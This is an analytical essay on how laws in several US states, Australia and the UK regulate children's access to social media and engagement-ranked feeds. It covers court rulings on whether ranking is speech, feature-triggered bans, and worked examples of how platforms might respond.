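Florida's law comes closest to Australia's ban. It stops children under 14 from opening accounts on platforms with addictive features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, according to The Straits Times' *Florida can enforce state law barring young kids from social media* (2026). To be covered, a platform must also use algorithms to select content based on users' data, and at least a tenth of its daily users under 16 must average two hours or more a day on it. Personalised ranking therefore partly determines which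 platforms the law covers. But the law doesn't restrict how a covered platform ranks posts, as long as the platform keeps out children under 14 and gets consent for those aged 14 and 15.

Texas and Utah have passed laws that move the age check to the app store. Apple or Google checks a customer's age once, then asks a parent for permission before a minor downloads an app. This could catch a child who types an older birth date into Instagram, though she could still open Instagram in a web browser. The judge who blocked the Texas law compared it to making every bookshop check its customers' ages at the door.

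Virginia's cap shortens a session without changing the order of the posts. In the invented example, a girl with time for only one post would still see the heated argument.

Minnesota's law is the only one in the table that concerns the ranking criteria. It makes platforms explain how they rank posts, including how they assess quality, but doesn't require them to change their ranking.

### What makes a feed "addictive"?

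New York and California go further and regulate the feed. Their 2024 laws bar covered platforms from giving anyone under 18 an "addictive feed" unless a parent agrees. The New York State Senate's *Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids act* (2023), the bill behind the New York law, defines such a feed as a service, or part of one, that recommends, selects or prioritises multiple posts from users "based, in whole or in part, on information associated with the user" or the user's device. California's definition is almost identical.

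Both laws leave a minor with plenty to look at.

| What a minor may still see without consent | Condition |
|---|---|
| Posts from accounts she follows | The platform uses no other information about her to choose or order them |
| Search results | They respond to the search and not to her profile |
| Private messages | None |
| The next item in a creator's existing series | In California, it must not play automatically |
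| Posts the platform picks without using information about her | None |

New York's lawmakers wrote in the bill that these feeds predict what will keep users engaged for as long as possible. But their definition depends on the data used for ranking and doesn't mention engagement, so the laws allow some engagement ranking and restrict some alternatives to it.

On a plain reading, a platform could replace its predictions about the girl with the average reaction of everyone who sees a post, because an average isn't information about her. Suppose the averages are as follows, with the same invented weights as before (1 for a like, 10 for a comment, 20 for a reshare).

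| Post | Likes | Comments | Reshares | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heated argument | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 1.24 |
| Friend's photo | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Extreme-diet video | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.35 |

The diet video drops to last place because the platform can no longer use the girl's own history with such videos. That is probably the most important gain for a vulnerable child. The argument still comes first because it provokes people in general.

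Suppose a platform asked the girl every week which posts she was glad to have seen, and ranked her feed by that alone. Her answers are information associated with her, so this would also be an addictive feed. So would a feed that learned from her "not interested" taps to show her fewer similar posts, as Ofcom's third measure recommends. New York lets her block or demote particular posts and accounts that she names, but the exception doesn't cover similar posts from other people. Without a parent's consent, a platform can't offer her the personalised feed that critics of engagement ranking want.

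There is a decent case for drafting the law this way. It is much easier for a regulator to check whether a platform uses a child's data than to check what the platform is maximising, and the girl's protection doesn't depend on the company choosing good ranking weights. Platforms can also still remove or demote material they consider harmful, because neither law regulates content moderation.

New York's final rules, which the attorney general released in July 2026, cover a platform if its monthly users spend at least 20% of their time on such feeds over any six-month period, according to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*. A messaging app whose users spent 15% of their time on personalised videos would fall outside the law.

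### Parental consent and age checks

If a parent consents, the platform can show the child the ordinary feed, ranked with the ordinary weights. In California, the platform must then limit the child to an hour of that feed a day by default, though the parent can change the limit. In New York, a platform also needs separate parental consent to send a minor notifications about the feed between midnight and 6am.

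When a platform can't give someone a personalised feed, New York forbids it from degrading the rest of the service or charging more for it as a result. A girl whose parents refuse to allow the feed can therefore still use the same app as her friends and see what they post. This spares her the worst position in the collective trap, which is being off an app her friends use. Both laws also protect 17-year-olds, whom an under-16 ban would not cover.

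The two states have treated unknown ages differently. New York will require a covered platform to establish that a user is at least 18, or get a parent's consent, before supplying a personalised feed. *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January* (Vielkind, 2026) reports that adults will therefore have to prove their age to keep their feeds. ZwillGen's *New York’s Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026) reports that the rules don't mandate a technology. Platforms must offer at least one method that needs no government ID, and each method needs annual certification that it meets the state's accuracy standards. One company told Vielkind that it can estimate whether someone is an adult from where they have used their email address.

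Until 1 January 2027, California's limits apply only to users whom a platform actually knows to be minors, which gives companies little reason to find out users' ages. From that date, a platform will have to apply them to everyone it hasn't "reasonably determined" to be an adult, under regulations from the state's attorney general.

Some adults may lose their personalised feeds too, because they object to the age checks or never complete them, and this group could be large. But for adults who pass a check, and for minors with consent, the platform can keep the same ranking objective as before.

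### Is ranking speech?

The First Amendment limits what a state may do to a feed only if the feed is somebody's expression, or if restricting it burdens the people who post and read there. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the leading case on platforms, the Supreme Court considered Texas and Florida laws that would have limited how large platforms remove or demote posts. The majority thought that a platform makes expressive choices when it applies its own standards to decide what to include, exclude or demote, much like a newspaper editor, whom a state normally can't force to print something.

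However, the majority said in a footnote that it was not dealing with feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online". Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a similar doubt about an algorithm that automatically shows each user whatever it predicts they will like. Most ranking in engagement-driven feeds fits these descriptions fairly well, so the court left open the question that matters most for New York and California.

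In *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, treated whether an algorithm is expressive as a matter of degree. An algorithm is more likely to be expressive the more it carries out human editorial directions, and one that only gives people what they appear to want probably isn't. The answer depends on how each feed works, so NetChoice couldn't claim on its members' behalf that their feeds are expressive. Meta, TikTok and Google then sued California separately and described their systems to the court.

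Judge Edward Davila ruled on their requests on 5 August 2026. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), Meta's expert listed predictions such as P(like), P(comment) and P(video completion), which the system combines into a single ranking score. The expert called them similar to the models used across the industry. This is better evidence that Meta still ranks by predicted engagement than the documents leaked in 2021, although it doesn't reveal how much each prediction counts toward the score. A YouTube executive, by contrast, told the court that YouTube's system is "optimized for long-term user satisfaction".

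The companies argued that their feeds carry a message, roughly "we think you will find this interesting". Davila replied that a company expresses something only when it decides what content to show, and here the content is chosen using a prediction from the user's own history. If a user gets a string of cat videos, for example, nobody at the company has decided that cats are good. When Meta bans hate speech, however, people at the company have made a moral judgment about content, and SB 976 doesn't affect such bans.

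The companies also pointed out that people had chosen engagement as the objective. Davila held that the companies hadn't shown this choice to be expressive either.

That step is debatable, because a platform that counts one reshare as much as twenty likes has made a judgment about what matters, even if it has no view on the posts' subjects. An editor who prints whatever sells best also presumably keeps his First Amendment rights. The best answer is probably that the editor still reads and picks the stories, whereas the recommender scores posts by how a particular user is likely to react. Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights*, calls the ruling a blow both to platforms' rights and to minors' ability to find lawful content they enjoy.

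Meta's other main argument was that moderation and personalisation are too intertwined to separate. The argument has some merit, because the same sum can include both a penalty for harmful posts and engagement predictions. But a platform could keep the penalty and replace the girl's predicted reactions with averages, as in the table above, so Davila seems right that a state can restrict one without restricting the other.

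If his approach survives, platforms that exercise less judgment over their feeds will get less First Amendment protection for those feeds. A company that ranked posts by its own view of their quality would have a stronger claim than one that ranked them to maximise comments and viewing time.

California's law may not survive the companies' appeal, though Davila refused to suspend the feed rules in the meantime, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). California filed its defence in October, as MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026) reports. The appeal concerns teenagers' speech as well as the platforms'. Mackey (2026), in *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights*, describes a brief from the Electronic Frontier Foundation and two other groups arguing that the law violates teenagers' rights. A fourteen-year-old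 who posts a song, for example, has an interest in reaching strangers who might like it, and most of them would find it through a recommender.

NetChoice argues that New York is both interfering with how platforms arrange speech and burdening the privacy of adults who want to keep their feeds, according to *NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules* (2026).

### What may a state do about age?

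Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to a law that restricts speech based on its content. The law must use the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling aim, and few laws pass. A law that restricts speech regardless of content faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires it to serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. This test gives legislatures considerably more room to regulate.

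In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to check ages. The majority applied intermediate scrutiny, even though the law singles out sexual content, because it reasoned that minors have no right to see material that is obscene for them and that age checks burden adults only incidentally.

This doesn't obviously apply to social media, where children have a right to see most of the content. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. In August 2025, the court let Mississippi enforce its social media law for the time being, but Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional.

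The appeals courts have nevertheless moved towards the states. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit sided with Ohio, whose law requires a parent's consent for under-16s. Masnick and Gellis of the technology site Techdirt, who strongly oppose these laws, had warned that *Paxton* wouldn't stay confined to pornography. In October the Eleventh Circuit ruled unanimously for Florida. It reasoned that the state's law, HB 3, applies whatever people discuss on a platform and is as likely to affect Truth Social as Instagram. It also lifted an injunction against Georgia's age-check law, according to Law360's *11th Circ. Says Ga. Can Enforce Social Media Age Check Law*.

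How strictly a court reviews these laws depends largely on whether it treats "social media" as a kind of speech or a kind of product. The judge who blocked Utah's law in 2024 thought its definition singled out social speech, so he applied strict scrutiny. The Ninth Circuit rejected a similar argument about California's SB 976, partly because the law covers any site where a personalised feed is a significant part of the service.

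Rules about features have had mixed results in court, depending on whether they restrict content. SB 976 would have hidden the number of likes on a post from minors by default. The Ninth Circuit treated this as a restriction on content, because it stops a platform from telling a child a particular fact, and found it likely to fail strict scrutiny. The court accepted a default that lets only a minor's connections see and interact with the minor's posts, because it applies whatever the posts say. That default should also reduce contact from strangers.

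### Are age limits easier to defend?

Age limits are probably easier to defend in court than feed rules at the moment, but the gap is smaller than one might expect. Florida and Ohio have won in federal appeals courts, while no appeals court has yet ruled on how the rules on personalised feeds apply to any particular company's feed. A state defending an age limit also doesn't have to argue about what an algorithm expresses. It can accept that social media is full of protected speech and still win if the court finds the law neutral and reasonably tailored.

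The advantage is recent, though. Davila first declined to block California's feed rules in late 2024, when judges had already blocked age laws in several states. California could also win its appeal if the Ninth Circuit agrees that these feeds aren't expressive, or if it decides they are but upholds the restriction under intermediate scrutiny, since it has already found that the Act as a whole doesn't depend on content.

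*Moody* has also made both kinds of law harder to strike down in their entirety. A challenger must show that a law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones, which means explaining how the law would affect a wide range of services. NetChoice failed to do that for SB 976's feed rules. According to EPIC, a privacy group that supports such laws, the Ninth Circuit applied the same standard in March 2026 when it let parts of California's children's design code take effect (*Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech’s Campaign for Broad Immunity*, 2026).

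A rule about what a feed must favour would be much harder to defend than a rule about whose data it may use. If a state required platforms to rank calm posts above angry ones, it would be preferring one kind of speech to another, and courts would almost certainly apply strict scrutiny. A requirement to give weight to users' stated preferences would be easier to defend because it would be neutral between topics, though no court has decided that.

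The First Amendment probably also helps explain why both feed laws stop at 18. Courts accept that states have a strong interest in protecting children, and they would be far less willing to let a state take personalised feeds away from adults who want them. The doctrine therefore steers legislatures towards age limits and restrictions on children's data, and away from the objective that ranks everyone else's posts. (State attorneys general have a separate route in suits over addictive design, including one against Meta that was due for trial in August 2026, according to the California Attorney General's office's *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order* (2026).)

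### Effects on minors' use

There don't seem to be any published measurements of how these state laws have changed minors' use of social media. New York's law hasn't taken effect, and lawsuits have interrupted or delayed several others.

The effect of the feed laws will depend heavily on how many parents consent to personalised feeds. If half of New York's parents consented and a tenth of minors passed as adults, 45% of minors would lose their personalised feed. If nine in ten parents consented, only 9% would lose it. Twitter's experiments suggest that these minors would spend less time on the service, but parents who refuse consent may be the ones who already limit their children's use.

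California's SB 976 required companies to report each year how many minors used their services and how many of those minors' parents had opted out of the restrictions. Judge Davila blocked that requirement, and the state didn't appeal. New York will make platforms keep monthly data on their age checks, including how many users they reclassify from adult to minor, according to Inside Privacy. Those records should show how well the checks work, but they won't show whether children spend less time scrolling.

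## Do bans give platforms a reason to redesign their feeds?

A plain age limit doesn't reward a company for improving its feed, because its fourteen-year-old users have to leave the platform regardless of what the feed shows them. Florida's law is a little different, because whether it covers a platform depends partly on the platform's design features. Australia added a similar test to its under-16 rule in March 2026, and the UK government included one in the ban it laid before Parliament on 8 December.

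If a ban applies only to platforms with certain features, a company can either keep under-16s out or remove those features. Whether the ban improves anyone's feed depends on which features it covers and whether removing them would cost the company less than losing its under-16 users.

### Australia's feature test

Australia's rule originally applied to services that had social interaction as a significant purpose and let people post and connect with each other. Since 26 March, it has covered such a service only if it also has at least one feature that the law calls "recommender" or "logged-in", according to *Social media minimum age restrictions*, a briefing from the law firm Clayton Utz (Gascoyne, Sivell and Grassi, 2026).

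A recommender feature lets a service use information about an account holder to choose what she sees. eSafety's *How to assess if a service is an age-restricted social media platform* interprets this information broadly, including her age, location and contacts, and anything the service infers from what she watches.

A logged-in feature is any of the following, if people need an account to reach it.

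| Feature | What counts |
|---|---|
| Endless feed | A feed with no end, or one that seems endless because it adds posts at intervals or when the user refreshes it |
| Feedback | Showing users how many people have viewed, liked or commented on their posts |
| Time-limited material | Stories, disappearing messages and livestreams that people can see only for a while |

A feature counts even if it is off by default. The test formally narrowed the rule, but the Australian Government said all ten platforms on eSafety's list had at least one of the features. It also said nothing would change for services it had already excluded, such as Discord and WhatsApp.

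The feature test has almost certainly not been repealed, although the *Online Safety (Age-Restricted Social Media Platforms) Amendment Rules 2026* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2026) are now labelled "No longer in force", with an end date of 12 August 2026. Under section 48A of Australia's Legislation Act (Federal Register of Legislation, 2019), an instrument that only amends another lapses automatically once it has commenced and parliament's time to veto it has run out, but its amendments remain in effect. Those amendments are now part of the main rules, the *Online Safety (Age-Restricted Social Media Platforms) Rules 2025* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025), which the Register recompiled on 26 March.

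### The UK's feature test

The UK ban would start on 26 May 2027 if both Houses of Parliament approve it. According to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Childhood first* (2026), it would apply to services that let users view other people's content and that have either an infinite feed, or both a prominent ability to interact and persuasive features such as visible likes, temporary posts or recommender algorithms.

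The UK government expects its account-age rules to cover YouTube, X, Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit, Threads, Twitch, Discord and Pinterest. It plans to exempt services whose main function is messaging, gaming, education, health, audio streaming or shopping, among others, according to EconoTimes' *UK Lays Rules That Would Raise Social Media Account Age to 16* (2026).

Self (2026), in *Under-16s to face social media ban from May 2027*, writes that a platform could fall outside the ban by replacing its infinite feed with a simple one. That wouldn't be enough for most of the big platforms. If Instagram dropped its infinite feed but kept likes, stories and comments, it would still meet the second condition. EconoTimes describes a change that goes further, with the platform removing the infinite feed and offering a basic view-only service.

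Companies don't have long to decide. Large services must refer themselves to Ofcom by 29 April, and Ofcom is due to publish its list on 7 May, only 19 days before the ban starts. A company that waited for the list would have little time to do anything except check ages.

### Which feeds would escape?

The table applies both tests to invented designs. In each design, people use the service socially, they can post and follow each other, and no exemption applies.

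| Design | Australia | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Thirty posts a day, ranked by the girl's predicted engagement, with likes and comments | In scope | In scope |
| The same thirty posts, with no likes or stories and almost no interaction | In scope | Out of scope |
| An endless feed of followed accounts, newest first, for account holders | In scope | In scope |
| Thirty posts ranked by everyone's average reactions, with comments but no like counts or stories | Out of scope | Probably in scope |
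| Thirty posts ranked by what the girl says she was glad to have seen, with comments | In scope | In scope |

The second design, a finite feed ranked for engagement, could escape the UK ban. It might still help the girl, because reaching the end gives her a moment to stop, which should lower *p* in the chips model. But the limit also makes the ranking matter more. If the platform picks thirty posts from 1,700 candidates by predicted engagement, the heated argument may well get in and the friend's photo may be left out, though she might eventually have reached it in an endless feed.

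Australia's rules still cover the same feed because the platform uses her account history to fill it. Loading posts in batches wouldn't exempt the platform, since eSafety counts a feed as endless if it loads another thirty posts when she swipes down. To be exempt, the platform would have to stop using information about her, but it could still rank posts by average reactions. As with New York's law, the diet video would lose the boost it gets from her viewing, and the argument would probably still come first.

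It is less clear whether an Australian service could show a child a finite list of her friends' latest posts. eSafety counts a contact list as account information, so on a literal reading even this list would be a recommender feature. But the government's explanatory statement describes "for you", "explore" and "discover" feeds, which suggests the government meant something narrower. New York avoids the problem by expressly allowing posts from accounts a child follows.

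Another oddity arises because a logged-in feature counts only if it is closed to people without accounts. Suppose a video site shows everyone the same endless feed, with no like counts or temporary posts. The site is in scope if watching requires an account, but not if the company lets anyone watch the same feed.

The UK government, by contrast, plans to present further regulations by May 2027 that would stop companies from getting round the ban by offering features such as infinite feeds to people without accounts. If the regulations work, they would block the route that most Australian children who lost their accounts have taken.

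Neither test depends on what the recommender maximises. If a company replaced predicted engagement with the girl's own considered judgments, it would still be in scope in Australia, because her answers are account information. In the UK, it would also have to give up prominent interaction to fall out of scope. An endless feed in date order is in scope in both countries, even though it has no engagement ranking.

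### A company's choice

In this invented example, a platform earns 100 a year from under-16s in one country and 900 from everyone else. If the country introduces a feature-triggered ban, the company can comply in three ways.

| Choice | Revenue from under-16s | Revenue from everyone else | Extra cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep under-16s out | 0 | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| Build a separate version without the features | 40 | 900 | 25 | 915 |
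| Remove the features for everyone | 40 | 810 | 0 | 850 |

The separate version keeps only 40 of the 100, because many children leave and the rest spend less time on it. The company is still 15 better off than if it kept children out. Removing the features for everyone keeps the same 40 but loses 90 from older users, so it would leave the company worse off.

The third choice beats the first only if older users' revenue falls by less than 40, or about 4.4%. It beats the separate version only if that revenue falls by less than 25, or 2.8%. Losses that small seem unlikely, since companies use these features to keep people on the service.

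A feature-triggered ban can therefore give a platform a reason to redesign its feed for children but not for everyone else. The fourteen-year-old might get a calmer feed, while her seventeen-year-old brother would see the same one as before. Lisa Nandy, the UK minister responsible, blamed the problem on "the commercial architecture we have allowed to grow up around them". In this example, the company still earns 900 of its 915 from that architecture.

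Even the separate version would help the company only if it fell outside the law's scope. When eSafety decides whether social interaction is a significant purpose of a service, it considers how all users behave, and gives no meaningful weight to a company switching off social features for one age group. Because of this and the rule about default settings, a teen mode inside Instagram wouldn't take Instagram out of scope. The company would probably need a separate service, which would cost more and might keep fewer children, since their older friends and relatives would be elsewhere. If it kept 20 instead of 40, the company would lose 5 by building it and would do better to keep children out.

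UK ministers chose to restrict accounts for under-16s, though they could have restricted only features. Section 214A of the Online Safety Act, which Parliament added through the *Online safety etc* part of the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026, allows regulations that keep children from particular functions as well as from whole services. A pure feature restriction would have let the girl keep her Instagram account without the endless feed.

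They plan to regulate contact with strangers and livestreaming function by function. The restrictions would apply to under-16s on every service that offers these functions, unless the company satisfies the government that it can manage the risks safely. This may be a better incentive to redesign, because a company could keep a function by making it safer, but the incentive doesn't extend to ranking.

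Enforcement matters as much as the exit. Suppose weak age checks leave 70 of the 100 on the company's ordinary feed. That is close to what happened in the first three months of Australia's ban, when about three-quarters of children with accounts kept them. In this example, the company earns 970, more than from any lawful choice. It would switch to the separate version only if it expected penalties of more than 55.

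Australia's maximum penalty has risen to A$54.6 million, whatever a company's size, according to eSafety's *Social media age restrictions*. In the UK, a large company can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. If the company earned its 1,000 only in the UK, the maximum fine would be 100, and a slightly better than even chance of having to pay it would be enough to deter the company. A much smaller chance would deter a global company.

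### How much are under-16s worth?

In the best-known estimate of what platforms earn from children, six platforms made nearly $11 billion from advertising to Americans under 18 in 2022 (Raffoul et al., 2023, *Social media platforms generate billions of dollars in revenue from U.S. youth*). Under-18s accounted for about 41% of Snapchat's US advertising revenue, 35% of TikTok's, 27% of YouTube's and 16% of Instagram's. Companies don't publish revenue by age, so these are rough figures modelled from public surveys and market research.

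To see how the under-16 share affects the choice, suppose under-16s account for half of each figure and everything else in the example stays the same. Results are per 1,000 of revenue, compared with keeping under-16s out.

| Platform with shares like | Revenue from under-16s | Gain from a separate version | Gain from removing the features for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapchat | 205 | +57 | +3 |
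| TikTok | 175 | +45 | −13 |
| YouTube | 135 | +29 | −33 |
| Instagram | 80 | +7 | −60 |

With a share like Snapchat's, redesigning the service for everyone roughly breaks even. With a share like Instagram's, it clearly loses money, and even the separate version is marginal. So if a ban leads any company to change its feed for adults, it will most likely be one with a very young audience, though a separate version pays better in every row.

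Annual revenue from children probably understates their worth to a platform, because some of them will keep using it as adults. A company might therefore run a children's version at a loss to stop a rival from winning them first. There also seems to be some demand among children. The UK government's consultation drew responses from about 14,000 children and young people, and 47% of the children who responded wanted access to at least some platforms, though consultation respondents aren't a representative sample.

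The cost of a separate version also falls if several countries accept the same one. For now, their tests differ. A personalised video feed that ends after thirty posts might pass in the UK if it had almost no interaction, but it would fail in Australia. A version that safely passed both tests would need a finite feed with no likes, stories or recommender, and it might not keep 40% of the revenue.

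### What platforms have done so far

No major platform seems to have escaped Australia's ban by redesigning its product. eSafety assessed the ten platforms against the new test in March and didn't change its view of any of them. All ten were still on its list in late July, nearly four months after redesign became a way out of the ban, so none had left the country either.

This isn't strong evidence that a feature test can't work. Large companies need more than four months to rebuild a service, and most of the children with accounts hadn't left. A company in the same position as the one earning 970 would also have done nothing. The UK rules are too new to have had an effect.

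Reddit's High Court case is partly an attempt to get out of Australia's ban by disputing its category. Self reports that Anna Sabine, a Liberal Democrat spokesperson, warned that platforms could "recategorise themselves" to avoid the UK ban. In Australia a new label shouldn't be enough, because eSafety gives more weight to how people use a service than to how the company describes it. But a real difference in category can keep a service outside the ban. eSafety considers Roblox mainly a gaming service, so the ban doesn't cover it, even though strangers can meet children there.

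Roblox has nevertheless changed its design for children. In September 2025 it made nine commitments to eSafety, including making under-16s' accounts private by default and switching off chat until it had estimated a user's age. In February 2026 eSafety announced that it would test whether the changes worked. According to Gascoyne and colleagues, the regulator was using powers separate from the ban, which also let it demand information from Roblox, Minecraft, Fortnite and Steam under threat of daily fines. The ban may still have helped, since Roblox made its commitments shortly before eSafety published its lists of which services the ban did and didn't cover.

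EconoTimes reported that Snapchat began switching off friend suggestions for under-18s in the UK in November 2026. Ofcom had asked for this under the existing law. Both companies changed who can contact a child because a regulator wanted specific changes, but neither change affects how a feed ranks posts.

Discord may be the most informative case. Australia excludes it from its ban, while the UK expects to include it. If Discord drops features in the UK that it keeps in Australia, the ban will be the obvious explanation. If it only checks ages, that will suggest that keeping children out was cheaper than changing the product.

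### Do bans replace wider reform or prepare for it?

Some critics think bans make feeds worse for children in the long run, because a company has no reason to build protections for users it officially doesn't have. For example, a company that keeps under-16s out earns nothing from better parental controls. Improving the feed of a fourteen-year-old who got past the age check might look like an admission that the company knew about her.

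Australia's ban may have weakened some existing protections for under-16s. Some industry codes contain measures for services that permit under-16s to have accounts. eSafety notes that these measures still apply to services outside the ban, which implies that they now have little effect on the ten platforms it covers, where many under-16s remain. The UK has less of this problem because its content duties protect everyone under 18, whether or not they are allowed on the platform.

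Another complaint is that a ban takes children from no account to the full feed overnight when they turn 16. eSafety accepts that the risks won't disappear on a child's sixteenth birthday. The UK government said in June 2026 that it would restrict some functions for 16- and 17-year-olds to prevent such an abrupt change, according to CMS's *The UK social media ban for children*.

How much that would change ranking is uncertain. In July the government planned to switch off autoplay and continuously personalised feeds by default for this age group, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). The December announcement mentions autoplay and overnight curfews but not personalised feeds, though EconoTimes still lists limits on personalised feeds among the plans. If the government has dropped those limits, a sixteen-year-old will get the same ranked feed as an adult, but without autoplay and with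 a curfew she can turn off.

The broadest objection is that a ban reduces the pressure for reform, because politicians can say they have dealt with the problem. Supporters reply that a ban is a first step that puts age checks in place and establishes that governments can regulate these companies.

| | Australia | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Wider duties on platforms | Government announced a Digital Duty of Care in November 2024 and published a bill in September 2026 | Children's safety duties began in July 2025 |
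| Ban | Passed in November 2024, began in December 2025 | Announced in June 2026, due to begin in May 2027 |
| Feature test | Added in March 2026 | Part of the ban from the start |
| Still to come | Parliament's decision on the bill | Rules on strangers, livestreaming, logged-out feeds and 16- and 17-year-olds |

Interest in wider reform continued after Australia's ban. According to MLex (2026), the Digital Duty of Care bill targets the same list of features as the ban's test and would let users choose whether algorithmically recommended content appears in their feeds. This is probably the best evidence for the view that bans are a first step, because lawmakers defined these features to decide which services children couldn't join, then reused the definitions in a bill that would affect adults' feeds.

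But the government had announced the duty of care in the same month that it passed the ban, so the idea can't be credited to the ban. The ban went from introduction to a final vote within that month, while the duty took nearly two years to become a bill. The ban may have delayed the duty by taking up ministers' time and relieving the pressure on them, or a law about the design of every platform may be harder to write than one about age.

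In the UK the wider law came first, and disappointment with it seems to have strengthened the case for a ban. In April 2026 the government resisted an immediate ban but accepted a power to restrict children's access as a compromise with the House of Lords (DLA Piper, *Online Safety Act*, 2026). Less than seven weeks later, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced that the ban would go ahead (*Social media to be banned for under-16s in landmark government move*, 2026). Disappointment with the existing duties has continued. In November the chair of a Lords committee cited a new Ofcom report that found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the duties began (Communications and Digital Committee, *The Online Safety Act*, transcript, 2026).

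The UK sequence therefore fits better with governments turning to a ban when reform is slow than with a ban preventing reform. The Commons Education Committee had asked for a ban and design limits together, but ministers moved first on the ban and left most of the design rules for later. Opposition politicians have continued to raise the issue of design. On the night of the December announcement, the Conservatives' education spokesperson, Laura Trott, said that naming platforms wasn't enough and that addictive design still needed tackling.

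The new power lets ministers add rules without another Act of Parliament, as SCL points out. But they may use it only to protect children, so changing how platforms rank posts for adults would need a different legal basis.

Australia's eSafety commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, compares the ban to the introduction of seatbelts, which carmakers resisted before they began to compete on safety. The comparison supports design rules better than it supports an age limit, because carmakers had to fit belts for adults as well as children. A ban that applies only to platforms with certain features is more like a law that keeps children out of cars without belts. A manufacturer might respond to such a law by selling one family model with belts and leaving the rest of its range unchanged. A levy on harm, which some reformers propose, would affect what a platform earns from all its users.

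## Do opt-outs, defaults and time limits change what a feed optimises?

The under-16 bans leave 17-year-olds and adults with the same feed as before. Australia has passed a law that should let them switch that feed off, and the UK plans to change the default settings for 16- and 17-year-olds. Neither measure specifies what a recommender should maximise. But a ranking objective only affects people whose feeds it orders, so moving most people off the ranked feed would matter a great deal even if the objective stayed the same.

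### What Australia passed in November

The Digital Duty of Care Act passed on 25 November 2026, by 97 votes to 43 in the House of Representatives and 36 to 23 in the Senate, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026). To get it through the Senate, the government agreed with the Greens, a minor party, to change the penalties and add a right to sue. Much published commentary describes the September draft, which differed from the final Act in several ways.

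| | September draft | Act as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Feed choice | Platforms notify users and let them choose a default feed | Platforms must offer a way to turn off the algorithmic feed; ministerial rules will settle the details |
| Maximum fine | About A$109 million | A$109.2 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |
| Compensation | No dedicated right to sue | Individuals and groups can sue |
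| New kinds of harm | The minister could define them | Parliament has to legislate |
| Start of the main duties | 12 months after royal assent | After a 12-month transition |

The general duty is to "take appropriate action to ensure a safe online environment" (Information Age, *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions*, 2026). It covers games and AI chatbots as well as social media. Platforms must also write a risk assessment every year and identify major design changes, such as endless scrolling, that create new harms (Smalley, *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*, 2026). A company that assesses the risks of endless scrolling doesn't automatically have to remove it, but the regulator could ask why it hasn't.

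For users under 18, the duty extends to harmful design features. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) gives the example of a service that keeps steering a young user towards material encouraging eating disorders. Deleting one reported post would not stop this. The UK's main content duties exclude harm that comes only from how a service spreads content, so the Australian duty could affect ranking more. But a platform might still be able to meet the duty with a better filter and continue to rank everything else for engagement.

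The government also wanted to stop platforms from giving certain features to under-16s, with or without accounts. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) discusses design features that the bill "deemed" to have negative behavioural impacts. A rule that included children without accounts would close the biggest gap in the age limit, since most children who lost their accounts kept watching logged out. But coverage of the final Act describes its design protections as applying to under-18s in general, and it isn't clear that the stricter rule for under-16s survived intact. The rule would also require platforms to estimate the age of people who haven't logged in, and they have found this hard even with account holders.

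### Fines and lawsuits

The maximum fines are much larger than those for breaking the age limit, which are capped at A$54.6 million whatever a company's size. The 5% maximum applies once worldwide turnover passes A$2.184 billion, so a company with a turnover of A$4 billion could be fined up to A$200 million. A court decides the amount. *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech* (Stan, 2026) reports that the communications minister, Anika Wells, has pointed out that European courts tend to award only part of the maximum.

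The right to sue could matter more, because it doesn't depend on a regulator that may be too cautious or overstretched to act. Tina Popa, a law lecturer at RMIT University, thinks regulators' fines alone may be too weak to change the largest companies (So (2026), in *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*). Legal claims can lead to large payments. Meta recently agreed to pay US$18 billion to settle claims by several US states that it had targeted young people with features designed to keep them engaged.

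Individual claims will probably be harder to win. If the girl's parents argue that Instagram's ranking caused her eating disorder, they would presumably have to separate its effect from that of her friends, her searches and what she saw elsewhere. Even the large experiments on quitting social media can't do that. Her brother, who merely regrets spending two hours a night on videos, may not have suffered the serious harm the duty covers. Lawsuits therefore give companies more reason to avoid the worst outcomes than to rank ordinary posts differently.

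The duty may also miss some of what the Twitter audit found, which was mostly anger and hostility in political posts. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) called the September draft's protections narrow and contrasted them with the EU's Digital Services Act, in which risks to democracy are central.

Angus Taylor, the opposition leader, has promised to repeal the law if his party wins the 2028 election. The main duties should start in late 2027, so companies may reasonably wonder whether the law will last long enough to justify an expensive redesign.

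### Which feed opens first?

Under the plan in the Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My way* (2026), platforms would notify new and existing users and ask whether they want personalised recommendations by default or want to opt out of them. In October, Wells said the choice was for people over 16 and described the alternative as a feed of "friends and creators they follow", according to The Queenslander's *Social media bill revamp snatches minister’s powers* (2026).

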